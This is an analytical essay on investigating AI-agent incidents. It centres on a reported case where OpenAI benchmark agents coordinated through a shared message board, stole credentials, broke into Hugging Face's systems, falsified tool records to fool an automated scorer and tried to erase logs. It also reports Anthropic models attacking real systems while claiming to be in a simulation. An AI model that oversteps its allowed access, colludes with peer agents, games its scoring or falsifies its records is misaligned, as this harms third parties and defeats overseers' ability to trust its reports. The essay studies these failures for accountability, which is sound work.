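The more agents run in parallel, the more chances there are for a rare behaviour to occur, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If one run in 10,000 leads an agent to leave a note for others, a company with a single agent will probably never see it happen. Among 30,000 agents it will happen about three times, and a single note can influence all the other agents if they can read it.

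Messages between agents should be recorded as inputs, alongside the prompts, because agents acted on them. One agent on the board had promised to take down its own target program as an experiment, which would almost certainly make it fail its task. It then tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result "saves hundreds", and the first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in. An investigator who had only the task prompt would see no reason for the agent to wreck its own chances. One of the researchers Wijk and colleagues spoke to noted that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated requests from their peers as instructions.

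### What OpenAI withheld, and the case for withholding

OpenAI's technical report does not include the prompt. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that ExploitGym comes with a few standard templates, which a company can use verbatim or customise, and that OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. Forlini adds that the report has no code snippets and leaves out the "chilling examples" of agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticises the report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models.

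The outside reviewers published more, but OpenAI cited intellectual property and removed some of the context on how it had trained and used the prototype, as well as various figures, including the agents' budgets. The reviewers' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the reviewers paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets.

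The case for secrecy is stronger for some fields than for others. A developer's training methods are valuable to its competitors, and an exact token budget may reveal something about cost or design. The case for withholding the task prompt is much weaker. If OpenAI used a standard template, it could have said so in one sentence, and if it changed the template, readers most need to see the changes. A developer that won't publish an amount can also publish a ratio, as OpenAI did with its 100-fold reduction. For example, outsiders would learn most of what they need from "twenty times the largest budget available to customers".

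Personal data is a more serious obstacle to publishing the transcripts, partly because it belongs to other people. The transcripts from July contain credentials and private files that agents took from Hugging Face and its users, and publishing them in full would expose that data again. Publication can also weaken security, because a transcript may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. A published test can also end up in the training data of future models, which would spoil the test.

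Ezell and colleagues answer these objections by separating what goes into a report from what the developer keeps for investigators. The report would contain redacted logs, the exact model version and basic facts about the tools. The developer would keep the complete logs, training documentation and scaffold code, and share them on request. Kirgis and colleagues likewise propose anonymising transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. The July investigation is some evidence that this works, since the reviewers read unredacted transcripts and could still publish most of their conclusions.

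Confidential filing has drawbacks too. Ezell and colleagues warn that a regulator may lack the expertise to analyse what it receives, and that nothing currently ensures that a private analysis leads to public accountability. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worry about leaks and about attacks on the reporting system itself, which would hold details of other organisations' weaknesses. A developer can also file only what it has kept. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. Anthropic took more than three months to discover the earliest of the intrusions it disclosed in July. It still had the transcripts because they came from its own tests, but transcripts from a customer's agent on the default terms might have been gone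 by then.

On balance, a developer should publish the prompts, the scaffold's main features, the safeguards and the rough quantities, and file the training details and full transcripts confidentially. It should also list the fields it has left out, so that readers can tell whether missing information was withheld deliberately or overlooked.

### A record sheet for the Hugging Face incident

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures involving AI agents. It requires a supporting quotation for every record and, usefully, marks a field as missing when the source doesn't establish it. Its analysis omits some fields because so few sources covered them adequately. These include the privileges an agent's tools had and whether safeguards worked, which an investigator of an intrusion would want to know early on.

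The sheet below follows the same rule but distinguishes three kinds of gap. "Withheld" means OpenAI removed the information from the reviewers' account. "Not stated" means neither OpenAI nor the reviewers gave it. "Lost" means the record itself is incomplete.

| Field | Value | Source | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Internal research prototype, about 95% of the agents in the attack; GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% | Wijk and colleagues | Not stated: checkpoint identifiers |
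| Post-training | Prototype trained for persistence and collaboration, partly while an earlier message board was open | OpenAI | Withheld: further context on training and use |
| Safeguards off | Cybersecurity classifiers, production system prompts, auto-review | OpenAI | Not stated: what else "reduced safeguards" covered for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Scaffold and tools | Isolated containers; tools could include a command line, Python, a browser and package installation | OpenAI | Not stated: scaffold version; exact tools in these runs |
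| Network | No direct internet access intended; packages through Artifactory | OpenAI | None that affects the account |
| Credentials issued | A shared Artifactory credential, which OpenAI removed from new workloads on 5–6 July | OpenAI | Not stated: what replaced it, if anything |
| Credentials obtained | 14 from a public dataset; others from Hugging Face's production systems and elsewhere | OpenAI | Not stated: a complete inventory |
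| System prompt | Apparently a lightweight, generic one, as is usual for research models | OpenAI | Not stated: the text |
| Task prompt | Exploit the target through one specified vulnerability; other routes will fail | Wijk and colleagues | Not stated: the text, and whether OpenAI customised the template |
| Solvability | 198 of 898 tasks never solved | OpenAI | Unknown: how many are truly impossible |
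| Scoring | No model checked transcripts for the intended method | Wijk and colleagues | Not stated: the scoring code |
| Reasoning budget | A range, some far above customers' limits; many runs lasted several days | OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues | Withheld: the amounts |
| Parallel agents | Tens of thousands launched; about 1,200 on the board; about 700 in the attack | Wijk and colleagues | Not stated: the exact number launched |
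| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files on the main board | Wijk and colleagues | Not stated: the full text. Some traffic went through other channels |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with raw reasoning, read mostly by AI agents on the reviewers' behalf | Wijk and colleagues | Withheld: all but thirty raw passages. Lost: small parts of most transcripts |

The one "unknown" differs from the other gaps because it's a fact about the benchmark that perhaps nobody has established. Most of the other gaps are in the inputs. Together, OpenAI and its reviewers describe what the agents did almost hour by hour, but an outsider who wanted to recreate the situation and see how often a model behaves this way would lack the checkpoint, both prompts, the budget and the scaffold.

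A smaller company's sheet would have different gaps. The haulage company could record its system prompt, task prompt, tools and network settings in an afternoon, but it would have to ask the developer which checkpoint had handled its requests that evening and how that checkpoint had been trained. The supplier whose server the agent entered could fill in only one credential and the time of a login.

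## How far can the logs be trusted?

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning in the Hugging Face incident comes from transcripts that are incomplete and, in places, false. The outside reviewers also left most of the reading to a model that had taken part in the attack. The evidence is still good, but it supports some findings much better than others.

### Building the evidence

One of the two sources Wijk and colleagues used was a copy of the part of Artifactory that agents had used as their main message board. It held about 20 million files and directories, of which 1.2 million had names starting with the two letters agents used to mark a message. Agents had cut many files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the 1.2 million entries made up only about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The reviewers examined the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and concluded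 that those entries did not look like deliberate communication.

The other source was about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI collected most of them with a simple search for ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July whose transcripts mentioned the board's location. The search returned 1,074 runs of the research prototype and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest came from an earlier, overlapping set of about 285 that OpenAI had picked out by looking for signs of the intrusion.

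The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no time for each action, which made it hard to work out who had influenced whom. The reviewers therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and assumed the actions in between were evenly spaced. To test this method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the known times tend to cluster together.

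The reviewers' timeline can also be checked against the one in OpenAI's own report, which they did not see before both reports came out on 26 August. The reviewers put the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July (OpenAI gives 09:41), the first leak of files from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 the next morning (04:38), and the first command there at around 16:00 (16:07). The two timelines aren't fully independent, because the reviewers relied on earlier timelines from both companies for some technical details, but the hour-by-hour sequence looks reliable.

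The finer details are less certain. The reviewers say an agent found two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14, perhaps because the reviewers' account stops at the first ones the agent tested. The reviewers also couldn't tell which agent was the first to falsify a tool record, because the candidates were close together in time and the timestamps might be wrong.

### Estimating how much was missing

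The most useful thing the reviewers did was to test their own coverage. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, and it couldn't trace the last one at all. (The rows of the reviewers' table add up to 101, so they probably counted one message twice.)

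Some of the six messages were missing because the transcript ended while the agent was still running. Others were lost when a reset returned an agent's container and memory to an earlier state and erased the record of what had happened since. Two of the messages came from a single agent, whose reasoning shows that it found messages in its own name that it did not remember sending.

The reviewers concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. "Well over 95%" is slightly more than their sample of 100 messages supports by itself. If 99 of the messages have a known author, the true share could be as low as about 94.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If 93 have a known action, the true share could be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

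The same test had earlier shown how incomplete the first data were. On their second visit, the reviewers had only the 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They sampled 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face and could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then assembled the larger set. The reviewers discovered the falsified tool records only on the third visit, when they had this set. If they had published after the second visit, they would have left out the finding that matters most for judging their evidence.

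The test could also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main board. The sampled messages came from that board, and OpenAI chose most of the transcripts because they mentioned it. Agents did communicate elsewhere, including through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through Artifactory. The reviewers' impression was that channels outside Artifactory carried a small minority of the messages, but there is no figure for them.

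### Records that agents falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, contain tool records that an agent falsified, so those records do not match what the tool did. In one case, a made-up word replaces the real output. Every case the reviewers found was a small and obvious test. They also searched for subtler falsification and for agents falsifying many records to reach a larger goal, and found neither. As far as their reasoning shows, the agents wanted to mislead the automated scorer.

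The figure of 96 is a minimum because the search missed several cases the reviewers knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about half did under looser criteria.

The transcripts remain usable mainly because the agents don't seem to have disguised their reasoning. The reviewers looked for agents shaping their chain of thought to fool the scorer and found no evidence of it. OpenAI also says its models reason very explicitly about these attempts at deception. An agent's reasoning can reveal a faked result when it includes the plan and then delight that the fake worked. The preparations also appear in the transcript as actions, so an investigator can compare the plan, the preparations and the result, and distrust a result that doesn't fit. But this depends on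 agents writing such things down. If a future model falsified its results without mentioning it, the transcript might look much like an honest one.

Many agents also aimed to remove things from their records afterwards. Some edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the reviewers' transcripts, which came from a different logging system. The reviewers found no successful edits to those transcripts up to 13 July. They are less sure about the message board. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of the cluster that ran it. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so the copy would reflect any deletions or changes made the day before.

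### Does OpenAI's account contradict this?

In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs. It says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". On the same day, the reviewers reported falsified tool output in the transcripts OpenAI had given them.

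The two accounts are consistent as far as the grader is concerned. OpenAI's grader never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so it did not need the transcript, and a falsified transcript could not affect the grade.

The monitors are harder to explain. These are programs, often other models, that check an agent's records for signs of trouble. They may read a different log from the one the reviewers received, but OpenAI doesn't describe one. The reviewers guessed that a model checking for cheating would have used the same transcripts they had.

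Alternatively, OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the system had written it. The logs may have recorded exactly what the agent received, even when that was false. This seems the most likely reading, and it would make both accounts true. But most people would take OpenAI's sentence to mean that the contents of the logs were reliable, and in at least 96 transcripts they were not entirely reliable.

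OpenAI's statement also covers only the attempts it observed, and the examples it lists differ from the technique the reviewers describe, so OpenAI may have been writing about other cases. But the reviewers sent OpenAI a draft with their new findings on 19 August, a week before publication, so it had time to address the difference. OpenAI could settle the question by saying which log its monitors read and comparing the 96 transcripts with it. Until then, the safest summary is that neither OpenAI nor the reviewers detected an agent altering a stored transcript, but some of the stored transcripts contain false tool results.

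OpenAI says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The falsified records do little to weaken this claim, because it depends mostly on the agents' reasoning, which they don't appear to have tampered with.

### Using one of the models involved to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 working years to read all 1,300. The reviewers gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free.

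The reviewers ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one type of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving humans. For each search, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in segments, listed the most relevant entries, and rated them from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote up their conclusions in well over a thousand pages. The reviewers read many of the board's messages themselves, but they mostly saw the parts of transcripts that an analysis agent had picked out.

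Several errors were caught. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In the clearest example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent's write-up didn't spell out that this was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers had another analysis agent look at the case, it suggested that the first one may have *overstated* the problem. It argued that other agents on the board had approved the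 change, and that the repository's owner might have approved it too, for all the agent proposing it knew.

The reviewers also had to consider whether GPT-5.6 Sol might be covering for the agents. They noticed no specific lies, but they aren't confident that they would have. A summary could also favour the agents for a more mundane reason. A long transcript is full of the agent's own justifications, and a model that summarises it may just repeat them.

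These problems affect some findings more than others. A person can check GPT-5.6 Sol's report that an agent did something by opening the transcript, but checking a report that it found nothing requires repeating the search. The conclusion that agents rarely thought about hiding from humans depends on a search that found very little, and an overly charitable reader would be likely to get this wrong. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, but it also relied on automated review of its models' reasoning, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

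Hugging Face analyzed the intruder's log with a model that had no part in the incident, though it didn't choose the model for that reason. Its staff began with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company during the analysis. The model helped them get through the log in hours instead of days. Safeguards also hindered the reviewers at OpenAI until OpenAI gave them access without the cybersecurity filters.

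Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready before an incident. Choosing one from a different developer than the model under investigation would be even better. Investigators can also measure how much their model misses by mixing in some transcripts that people have already read closely and counting how many of the known events it finds. They can then publish the result.

### What to keep, and who should keep it

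Established practice in digital forensics is to protect the integrity of evidence and keep a chain of custody. Integrity means the evidence hasn't changed since collection. Investigators normally copy the original, compute a hash of both versions, and then work on the copy. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the data does. The chain of custody is a written record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it. Nelson and colleagues ask incident responders to do much the same.

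A hash only shows that nothing has changed since somebody computed it. A hash of the message board from 20 July would not reveal what an agent with administrator rights had done on 19 July, and a transcript falsified before it was hashed would still pass the check. With AI agents, protection has to start during the run. The operator should send each tool call and result, with the time, to a separate system that accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. The operator should also keep a second record from a point outside the agent's machine, such as the network, because comparing the two records may expose a false result.

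Keeping these systems out of an agent's reach can be difficult. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from the cloud service where OpenAI kept its credentials. According to OpenAI, these included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, which had raised the alarm less than three hours earlier. OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to use them, but an intruder with them might be able to interfere with the record of its intrusion.

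Responders can destroy evidence too, because their first job is to get the intruder out. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the compromised Artifactory's storage before rebuilding it. That may be why it can still quote agents' notes from May, even though the rebuild cleared the live message board. After the alert on 19 July, it wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised, and its report doesn't mention copying the disks first. According to the report's timeline, containers and storage volumes that agents had created were deleted at 17:11 that day, but the timeline doesn't identify who deleted them. OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. If agents deleted the containers and volumes, they may have removed evidence of what they had done. A chain of custody would record any deletion by staff, including who did it and why.

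The affected organisation should keep its own logs, which are the best independent check on the operator's. An agent that falsifies its transcript doesn't change what another company's server recorded. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings and confirmed that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same storage account in its own investigation. The transcripts also show the agents losing access on 13 July, when Hugging Face reports cutting it off.

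Even so, an intruder may be able to alter some of the records an affected organisation holds. Hugging Face's engineers, in the passage Schneier quotes, say they reconstructed the attack from agent logs retrieved from an outside sandbox. The agent had administrator rights on that sandbox and could in principle have altered the logs. Logs from Hugging Face's own servers are better evidence, except those on any machine the agents had taken over. Neither OpenAI nor the reviewers describe comparing the 96 falsified transcripts with Hugging Face's server logs, which would be a sensible next step.

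Logs show what a model did once. To find out how often it would do the same thing, investigators have to run it many times from the same saved situation, which is called resampling. Only the developer can preserve the checkpoint needed for this. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype from research access. It also moved the checkpoints of that model family to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

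This is a reasonable way to treat a model that has broken into another company, and it preserves the weights. But it prevented the reviewers from running the model to test their explanations. The weights will also be of little use later unless OpenAI keeps the decryption key, the scaffold, the prompts and a copy of the test environment. A developer in this position should state how long it will keep all of this and who can authorise a supervised test.

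### Describing the evidence in a postmortem

A postmortem should explain how its authors selected the records, roughly what share of the activity the records cover, and how they estimated that share. It should list the known gaps, including periods and channels with no records. For each main source, readers need to know who collected it and when, whether the agent could have altered it, and what checks the authors made. If a model read the records, the postmortem should name the model, list its known errors, and mark the findings that no person has verified.

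A small incident needs only a paragraph. Suppose the haulage company from the earlier example has compared its transcript with the supplier's server log. Its postmortem might include the following:

> The company holds the full transcript of the run, which contains 212 tool calls over 48 minutes. The scaffold stored it on a server for which the agent had no credentials. The head of IT copied and hashed the transcript on the day the supplier called. The supplier's log matches it on the login and the copying of the library. The log also shows a download of the customer list that does not appear in the transcript, and nobody has yet explained the difference. A model from another developer summarised the transcript, and two engineers then read all of it. The company has asked the agent's developer to preserve the checkpoint but has not had a reply.

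The unexplained download is the most important detail for the supplier, which has to decide what to tell its customers. An author who relied on the transcript alone would have reported that the agent copied only the library.

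## Can a postmortem say what an AI system intended?

The supplier in the haulage example has a log showing that the agent downloaded its customer list, and it will want to know whether the agent meant to. A postmortem can often answer part of that question, but its author has to split the question up first, because "intended" runs together at least four claims:

- what task people gave the agent
- what aim it was pursuing at the time, meaning the result its actions were directed at
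- whether it recognised that it was out of bounds
- whether it tried to conceal what it did, and from whom

The haulage company has a record of the engineer asking the agent to repair a build. When the agent logged in to the server, it was fairly clearly trying to get the missing library. The copied customer list is harder to explain, because it has no use in a build. The agent may have copied a whole folder while searching, or it may have been doing something nobody has worked out yet. Its chain of thought may show whether it recognised the server as off limits. In its closing message, the agent mentioned a restored component but not the borrowed password, which might be concealment or just brevity.

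### Evidence for each claim

The prompts show what task an AI system was given, but they may not include the limits on how to do it. OpenAI instructed the ExploitGym agents to use one specified vulnerability and nothing else, but Anthropic found that none of the prompts in its four incidents stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could look for the flag. Investigators can therefore write that OpenAI's agents broke an explicit rule, but only that Anthropic's models went beyond what the testers meant, which a professional human tester would presumably have understood without being told.

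An agent can misjudge whether a system is real, who owns it, or whether it has permission to attack it. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the test network could reach it and the names matched. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was a simulation. Anthropic's internal research model took strangers' machines for targets belonging to other competitors. A postmortem can fairly say that Opus 4.7 knew the company was real, but not that it knew it had no permission to attack it.

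The Hugging Face incident offers clearer evidence that agents recognized they were exceeding their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the intrusion was outside the intended scope, and continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues had a model check samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of this recognition. The model often found agents stating that the activity was unintended, and found none concluding that hacking Hugging Face was a proper part of the task.

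The agents also set some limits themselves. One found email credentials on a machine that agents had taken over, and considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked the message board for consent. Another agent, apparently the one that had originally found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. A postmortem would miss this if it reported only that the agents "ignored ethical limits" or described them as having no concept of a limit.

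An author who describes concealment should specify whom or what the agent was hiding from. In July the agents were mainly hiding from a scorer they imagined, though they also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues found only a few signs of attempts to deceive people. In one case, an agent chose a particular stolen account to request access to a dataset because it looked more established and so more likely to win approval. The target of that deception was whoever was handling the request, whether or not the agent's reasoning mentioned a person.

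### Were the agents after the answers or the scorer?

OpenAI and its outside reviewers disagree about the agents' aim. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and tried to do this at Hugging Face. The reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

The reviewers' numbers come from 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. A model read their transcripts and tagged every motive it found. It tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer or its source code, and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 had both tags. Across all seven categories, which also included gaining shared infrastructure and helping peers, the model tagged an average of 3.7 motives per agent.

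The tags alone can't settle the disagreement. When the model had to pick one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The reviewers did not have time to check these labels in detail and warn that the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might seek another agent's transcript to copy a solution or to find out how the scorer had treated it.

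The agents' actions are better evidence of what they intended. They had worked out how to generate the flag for any task on the first night, more than two days before the attack. If the flag was all they wanted, they could have stopped then. Instead, they warned new agents not to look at the flag, because they expected the scorer to search each transcript for its first appearance. Agents near the end of their runs set up scripts to report to the message board when the scorer started. Those agents would never see the reports, which could only help others understand the scorer. One script captured the beginning of the command that launched the scorer.

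Some evidence still supports OpenAI's version. The search for Hugging Face credentials began when an agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Agents later copied a large private CyberGym file. A worked solution that used the intended vulnerability would also have been worth stealing, because it could have satisfied the scorer the agents imagined, and a bare flag would not have. But there may have been no solutions to steal. Nearly all the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many agents were already confident that theirs was impossible.

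The reviewers' account is probably the better one for most agents, while OpenAI's fits a substantial minority. Both accounts are compatible with a broader aim of getting a passing score by a route the instructions ruled out. Some agents had no clearer plan than that. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that the logs there might contain "novel exploration" and that it had plenty of budget left. Another, which coordinated much of the work on the board, hoped that Hugging Face was hosting the test's target programs.

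### Why the difference matters

If the agents were looking for benchmark solutions, the obvious fix is to block access to them. OpenAI would keep answer files off connected networks and retire benchmarks whose answers had leaked. Hugging Face, which stores a lot of benchmark data, would review who can read its private datasets.

None of this would have helped much if the agents already had the flags and were worried about how a scorer would judge them. In that case, OpenAI should tell agents how it will score them, remove the impossible tasks, and give agents a way to report that they are stuck. It should also expect agents to look for the scorer's code and logs wherever they think those might be. The factors OpenAI blames elsewhere in its report, including impossible tasks and long, persistent runs, fit this explanation better than its sentence about solutions does.

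Anthropic has tested one of these repairs on its own internal research model, which had started attacking strangers' machines after its assigned target shut down partway through an exercise. Anthropic reran the model from around that point, with new instructions that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model abandoned the task within four turns every time. When the reruns started later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The result may not carry over to OpenAI's prototype, but it suggests that offering an exit works best before an agent starts looking for a way around the problem.

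### Running the same moment again

Those reruns are an example of resampling. The model continues repeatedly from a chosen point in the transcript, and a grader, usually another model, counts how often the action recurs. The investigator can test a claim about motive by changing one thing in the transcript and comparing the counts. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulations, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often.

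Anthropic tried to explain what Mythos 5 intended in a run where it published a malicious package on PyPI. In July, the company said that Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The researchers altered the results of the model's tool calls at two moments, one while it was still exploring and one just before it committed to the PyPI plan. The changes made the outside systems look more clearly real or more clearly fake. At the second moment, evidence that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time whichever evidence it saw. In one run it wrote that the site looked real, or else like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding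 regardless".

When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So a postmortem can state that the model stopped when told outright that a target was real, and that strong hints were not enough to stop it. It would be wrong to write that the model thought it was all a game or that it didn't care whether the target was real.

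Resampling can also correct an account that flatters the model. The internal research model stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays and carried on in most of them. Swapping in a fictitious name reduced the 5.5% to zero, so the real name had some effect. Someone with only the original transcript couldn't see how rarely the model backs off, and might reasonably report that it does so when it discovers a real victim.

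Resampling can mislead because another model has to invent the tool results after the restart, and they may not be realistic. The transcript before the restart may also be full of bad behaviour, which the model being tested then continues. Anthropic measured this effect by inserting a reminder to stay within scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder came last in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic puts most trust in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will probably make the same mistake in both.

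Anthropic also tested models in a replication of the incident, using a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. It reports that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The model started afresh in a simulated environment built to resemble the incident, so this figure is not the chance that the original run would have gone the same way. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions roughly 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

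A separate investigation found the same mismatch between statements and actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the UK AI Security Institute's incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, along with simulated replications. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The paper also found similar results in models from other developers, and it recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

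### What written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's answer or action. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and a multiple-choice question takes much less written reasoning than a three-day intrusion.

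Anthropic's 2026 results are more relevant here. During the PyPI run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled evidence as a sign of the real internet in its reasoning only three times, or in about 1% of all actions. But the model could read the evidence correctly when Anthropic showed the same tool results to fresh copies of it, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems.

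The timing of the question also matters. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the PyPI plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that it might. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question included a promise to keep its answer private (27% compared with 13%).

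Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Its tools for reading the model's internal activity gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but the company calls these results inconclusive on their own. A chain of thought can also be an accurate record of bad reasoning. The tests support the claim that the model's "reasoning was biased towards continuing", but "it pretended to believe in a simulation" goes further than the evidence.

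An AI system's written reasoning can still be useful evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and that no company's most capable model could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without it. An agent planning a complicated intrusion therefore has to write down much of its plan, though not necessarily its reasons for adopting it.

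Anthropic found a bias towards reasons for carrying on, which suggests giving more weight to admissions than to excuses. A statement that the target is only a simulation needs independent support, because such a bias would produce it. An admission that the target is out of scope goes against the bias. The Hugging Face transcripts contain many such admissions, so the claim that agents recognised they were out of bounds is better supported there than in the PyPI case.

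Even if the agents' reasoning were perfectly faithful, it would not show one motive shared by hundreds of agents. One agent on the message board abandoned a risky experiment because it judged that the danger to its own score outweighed the benefit. Another had a very large budget left and at first objected to ending its run for the sake of the others, but then agreed. Two agents could run the same command with different aims, and one agent's aim could change over several days. A postmortem about a group should report how many agents it examined, how it chose them, and how many fit each description.

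### Is it a mistake to write that an agent "wanted" something?

Many readers will object to describing an AI system's aims. A model produces text and tool calls, and words such as "wanted" and "knew" suggest a person with feelings and a steady character. They can also shift attention from the company that ran the test to the software it was testing. Chains of thought make such words more tempting because they are full of human idiom. An agent deciding whether to sacrifice its run wrote of an "emotional check" and of what its "gut" advised. A postmortem that reported the agent felt torn would be treating these phrases as evidence of a feeling.

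In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to keep the useful part of this language. He argued that people can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. Someone playing a chess computer can't realistically predict its next move from its circuits, but can easily predict that it will defend its queen. For Dennett, a description in terms of goals is justified when it predicts behaviour reliably, even if the system has no inner life like a human's.

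This standard is hard to meet because almost any behaviour fits some goal after the fact. The author should therefore state what the proposed goal predicts and check it against other evidence. "The agents wanted the flags" predicts that they would stop once they could generate flags, but they continued. "The agents wanted the scorer to accept their flags" is the better description because it predicts the warnings to newcomers and the scripts left running for the scorer.

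Sometimes a goal isn't the best predictor of an AI system's behavior. The effect of Anthropic's reminder faded after three turns, which fits better with a tendency to continue whatever the recent transcript contains than with a determined agent's respect for the rules. When a plain description of a mechanism like this predicts more than a goal does, the postmortem should use it and leave the goal out.

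Criminal intent is a separate matter, because criminal law concerns the state of mind of a person, or of a company through its people. It distinguishes acting on purpose from acting knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for instance, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent can't be a defendant, and a note in its transcript that a server is out of scope does not show that anybody at the developer knew about the intrusion. Prosecutors would have to establish that knowledge from the staff's own messages and decisions.

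Anthropic uses "recklessness" to describe its models' tendency to keep working on a task even when this could lead to harm. In criminal law, the word usually means consciously taking an unjustified risk. An author who uses the word should define it, but it is better to describe what the model kept doing.

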